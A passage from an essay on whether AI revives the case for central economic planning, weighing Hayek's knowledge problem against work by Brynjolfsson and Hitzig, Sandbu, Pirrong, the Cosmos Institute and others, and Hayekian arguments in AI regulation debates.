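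Better methods have made more difference. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as the number of goods to the power of 2.37. If it also took one second for 12 million goods, it would take about five months for 12 billion. That method is mainly of theoretical interest, but practical programs have improved too. Some newer ones, such as Google's PDLP, work in many small steps, and the computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of links between goods. Shalizi's thousand years is therefore no longer a good estimate of how long the calculation must take.

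Linear programming also assumes that making twice as much takes twice the resources. But real planners face many all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a steelworks, which can make the best plan far harder to calculate. Shalizi pointed out that such choices cause trouble for markets as well.

Markets face a problem of numbers too, because a perfectly efficient market would in theory need a separate price for every good at every date and in every circumstance, such as boots delivered in March if the winter is wet. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note that Shalizi calls "seriously underbaked", suggests that requiring all these prices could replace one planner who cannot know enough with a huge number of traders who cannot take part in so many markets. Real markets have far fewer prices, so the proof of efficiency does not apply to them,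 and a fair comparison would be between an imperfect market and an imperfect plan.

### When headquarters knows what the manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig focus more on who has the knowledge than on how quickly anyone can solve the equations. In their model of a chain of cafés, local ownership was always better when only the manager could hold the local knowledge. They argue that AI is removing this condition because it makes written records much easier to search and use, can learn skills from recordings of people at work, and finds patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no person could pick out. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from sales data.

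Once this knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it along with the café and its ovens. The case for central ownership then depends again on λ, the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α, the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get alone.

Headquarters might still be unable to process everything it learns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. They assume that the managers are all alike and that only the K processed units gain from joint direction. Central ownership is certain to yield more in total if

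λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The formula comes from comparing incentives. Under central ownership, K managers each have an incentive proportional to λ. Under local ownership, all N managers have an incentive of 1 from working with headquarters, plus α(N + 1)/(N − 1) from what they could earn without it. The table shows how large λ must be for a chain of 100 units.

| Units headquarters can process | Manager could secure 20% alone | Manager could secure 80% alone |
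|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If headquarters can process only ten units and managers could secure 20% alone, joint direction must make their effort twelve times as productive to meet this test. If it can process all 100, their effort need only become about a fifth more productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move many organisations down the table. They cite an estimate that people consciously process only about 60 bits of information per second, whereas by 2025 an AI model could take in hundreds of pages at once.

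But capacity has to keep up with the size of the system. If headquarters can process 100 units and the chain grows to 1,000, λ must again be about 12. AI could also make local managers more capable, which would increase α and move the organisation from the middle column to the right-hand one. Knowledge can also flow outwards, and a café owner with access to everything headquarters knows about suppliers and recipes may need headquarters less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but think central control will still be more attractive where decisions depend heavily on each other.

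The model is about incentives to invest, such as a manager's reasons for learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and does not test whether headquarters makes good decisions. Joint direction never does harm, because λ is never below 1, so the model leaves out the danger in premise (4) that one bad forecast will affect every café. The local knowledge also exists from the start, and the only question is who can own it. The result therefore bears on the collection claim (a centre cannot gather the relevant facts in time) and the tacit claim (people cannot state some of what they know), but not on the discovery claim (some facts do not exist until people act).

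Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons some decisions may stay local. AI trained on past records can fail in rare situations. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so rovers must act on their own. Even if machines make every decision, their actions create new situations that nobody has planned for. The law may require a human doctor or judge, and people may prefer one anyway. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, although they think local decisions may keep an advantage during turbulence and innovation.

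They also present evidence that centralisation has begun. Besides the growth of retail chains, they cite research showing that firms which invest heavily in information technology become larger, and that the ten largest American companies make up about 38% of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010. But these figures measure the size of firms, and a large firm can leave most decisions to its branches, so they suggest next testing whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers.

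### Collecting the facts

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* commentator, went further and argued that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic. According to an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he thinks most people wrongly assume AI can only intensify capitalism. He suggests that AI could first learn from the prices of vast numbers of transactions and eventually outperform prices at predicting what people want and can produce.

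The economist Craig Pirrong replied with a scathing post on his blog, Streetwise Professor, titled *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He grants that AI might predict which car he would buy from his income, address and past purchases. But he doubts it could tell how much he values an extra hour of leisure compared with what he could buy by working, a preference that may change from day to day. Factories change too, as machines break and workers find better ways to use them, so an AI trained on past data would always be behind.

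The claim that central planners cannot collect the information they need is weaker than it used to be. An AI system can receive new data all day, and a sensor can report a broken machine within seconds. The value people place on leisure is a better example of information that is hard to collect, because no sensor measures it. But a planner could learn a lot about it by offering people different hours at different rates of pay and seeing what they choose.

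Pirrong's point about private information is harder to answer. Employers already spend a great deal on accounting systems and bonuses to find out what their employees know, and often fail. Better computers do not give employees a reason to be honest. A factory manager who wants an easy target can mislead an AI planner by running the machines slowly. The sensors will then accurately record output that is lower than it could be.

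In a 2023 article on the calculation debate, the economists Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel argued that even big data and quantum computing would not make central planning work. Very fast computers would mostly help planners calculate a plan, but Hayek's argument never centred on that calculation.

### Learning what people cannot say

AI has weakened the argument from tacit knowledge. Polanyi wrote that a theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves, although no engineer wrote down the whole skill as rules. They learned it from examples, much as people do. That people can't put a skill into words is therefore no longer a good reason to think that only people can have it.

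The Cosmos Institute essay accepts that cars can drive themselves but denies that this shows AI removes the limits. Driving takes place in a physical world with few possible actions, it argues, whereas a bank manager judging a borrower has to interpret intentions and social meanings. She also chooses what to ask, which affects what she learns. She has a reason to pay attention because she will suffer if the loan goes wrong.

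The essay's main objection is that someone has to decide what data to record about such meetings. If the records include the transcript and the loan's outcome but leave out the handshake and the pauses, the AI cannot learn from the omitted details. Whoever chose the data has already used the judgement that the AI was supposed to replace.

But a camera can record handshakes and pauses without anyone deciding beforehand that they matter. People also notice only part of what happens. An AI that talks to thousands of borrowers could choose its own questions and learn from the results. A bank could compare losses on the AI's loans with losses on the manager's to test which of them judges loans better. AI systems have already caught up with most human forecasters on questions about world events, which makes it hard to accept the essay's claim that nothing in the current trajectory suggests such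 systems are close.

It is harder to test whether an AI has the knowledge needed for a rare decision, such as whether a country should build a new port, than for one made thousands of times, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore now strongest for unusual decisions, where neither an AI nor a planner has many examples to learn from.

### Facts that planning might prevent anyone from finding

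Pirrong's best argument supports the discovery claim. Sandbu wants AI to learn from prices in many transactions, but if AI decides where resources go, many of those transactions will never take place. An AI trader can work out from share prices what other investors know, because those investors have bet money on their opinions. If a planner allocates all the capital, nobody makes these bets, so the AI has no share prices to learn from.

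This objection is weaker if planners keep part of the market. Consumers in Lange's model would still have chosen what to buy, and an AI could learn from their choices. It could also calculate values for leather and machines, as in the workshop example. But it would lose the opinions of people who might have invested in something no consumer had yet seen.

Pirrong uses electricity as an example. In much of the United States, a regional operator runs the wholesale market as a central auction. Power companies submit offers and buyers submit bids, which differ by place and by hour or even by five-minute interval. A computer then calculates which power stations should run, and the operator updates the schedule as conditions change. This closely resembles what Lange wanted. The centre does the calculation, but separate companies supply the numbers and risk their own money on them. The auction works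 for a product that everyone can define exactly, and it isn't needed to find out whether people want electricity.

According to the Cosmos Institute essay, entrepreneurs create knowledge when they try something, whether they succeed or fail. AI can reduce the cost of trying. A shoe company could have a model design a thousand boots, remove those that would fall apart, and ask simulated customers about the rest. But the simulated customers would be based on people who had never seen the new boot, so the company would still have to sell some real boots. A planning office could do the same, though if one model chose all its designs, they might all share the same mistake.

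*AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Shalizi, gives another reason to doubt that AI can simply replace dispersed knowledge. They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relations between people. Someone who asks a model a question is indirectly drawing on the work of everyone whose writing it was trained on. On this view, even a planner's AI would depend on many separate people continuing to find things out and write them down.

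Some proposals would use AI to change markets without replacing them. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute think customers too often pay for stand-ins, such as hours or subscriptions, because it costs too much to check whether they have benefited. They suggest that people could choose among competing AI intermediaries, which would bargain for many customers at once and pay suppliers for good results. A gym might then earn money for making its members healthier rather than for signing them up. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that the AI would have to define what counts as a benefit, and that customers might find it hard to judge between rival definitions. This is a real difficulty, but customers could still leave an intermediary they dislike for another.

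Nobody could leave a planned economy so easily. The essay points out that an entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system may not be able to restore it. One reader replied that the essay holds planning to too high a standard. Even if perfect planning is impossible, a state with sensors and language models could plan far more than states do now, and could do a lot of damage in the process.

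### A contest in software

Fernández Salguero tested a computer planner against two simulated markets in June 2026. Each simulated economy had 150 sectors and 140 firms. The program scored the results on eleven measures, including shortages, inequality, pollution and rights violations, where lower is better. The planner averaged 0.10 in the first ten economies, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with extra protection against shocks. It also had the lowest score in every other economy tested.

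The paper explains why this is not evidence that planning works better. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all, and no firm could move into them however high the price rose. The planner knew how much each sector needed from the others, but firms in the market did not have to buy these materials or take account of them. The planner also received a summary of hidden local information. The program set the planner's rights violations to zero in advance and gave the planner, but not the markets, a special rule to protect essential supplies.

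The contest therefore gave the planner most of the knowledge Hayek said it would lack. The contest also left out the invention of new products, except as a penalty in the score. Fernández Salguero recommends a fairer test in which planners and firms face the same production limits and each must discover what it needs to know.

### The argument in disputes over AI regulation

People also use Hayek's argument to oppose central control of AI itself. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (September 2026), Adam Thierer criticises proposals to pause AI development, license models or give governments a stake in AI companies. He compares the effort to align AI with human values to the planners' belief that society was a mathematical problem, and asks whose values the AI would follow and who would impose them. This is a serious objection to any body that would choose values for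 everyone, but a weaker one to requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities, which needs much less agreement.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers have more data than ever but still lack the knowledge they need. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, they would have to know how the sensors work and how much risk people in each community will accept. He notes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest in the question. He would rather let courts apply general laws on fraud, contracts and injury to each new case. Courts can then develop the law using what they learn from particular disputes, but they usually act after the harm has happened. That may be acceptable for libel by a chatbot, but not for an irreversible disaster.

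In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) is more worried about private power. He warns that AI could replace many of the people who process information for large organisations. Fewer people would then direct larger organisations, which could weaken political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. If so, leaving AI companies alone could concentrate decisions in the way Hayek feared. He does not conclude that governments must control AI centrally, and also considers how to encourage higher safety standards without formal regulation.

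Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* proposes a polycentric system in which cancer doctors would set standards for AI in cancer care, because they learn what works by using it. Malpractice insurers could base their prices on whether doctors follow those standards, and public buyers could refuse systems that don't meet them. States would still have to coordinate on a few problems, such as keeping the most powerful models secure and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One reader warned that professional bodies might call a technology unsafe merely to protect their members' jobs.

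Giving everyone their own AI would not necessarily solve these problems either. If each of the ten tannery owners around the lake had a separate AI agent, every agent might still advise its owner to dump waste in it. A single agent serving all ten could consider the whole group, but if it misjudged how much waste the lake could bear, there would be no other agent to advise differently.
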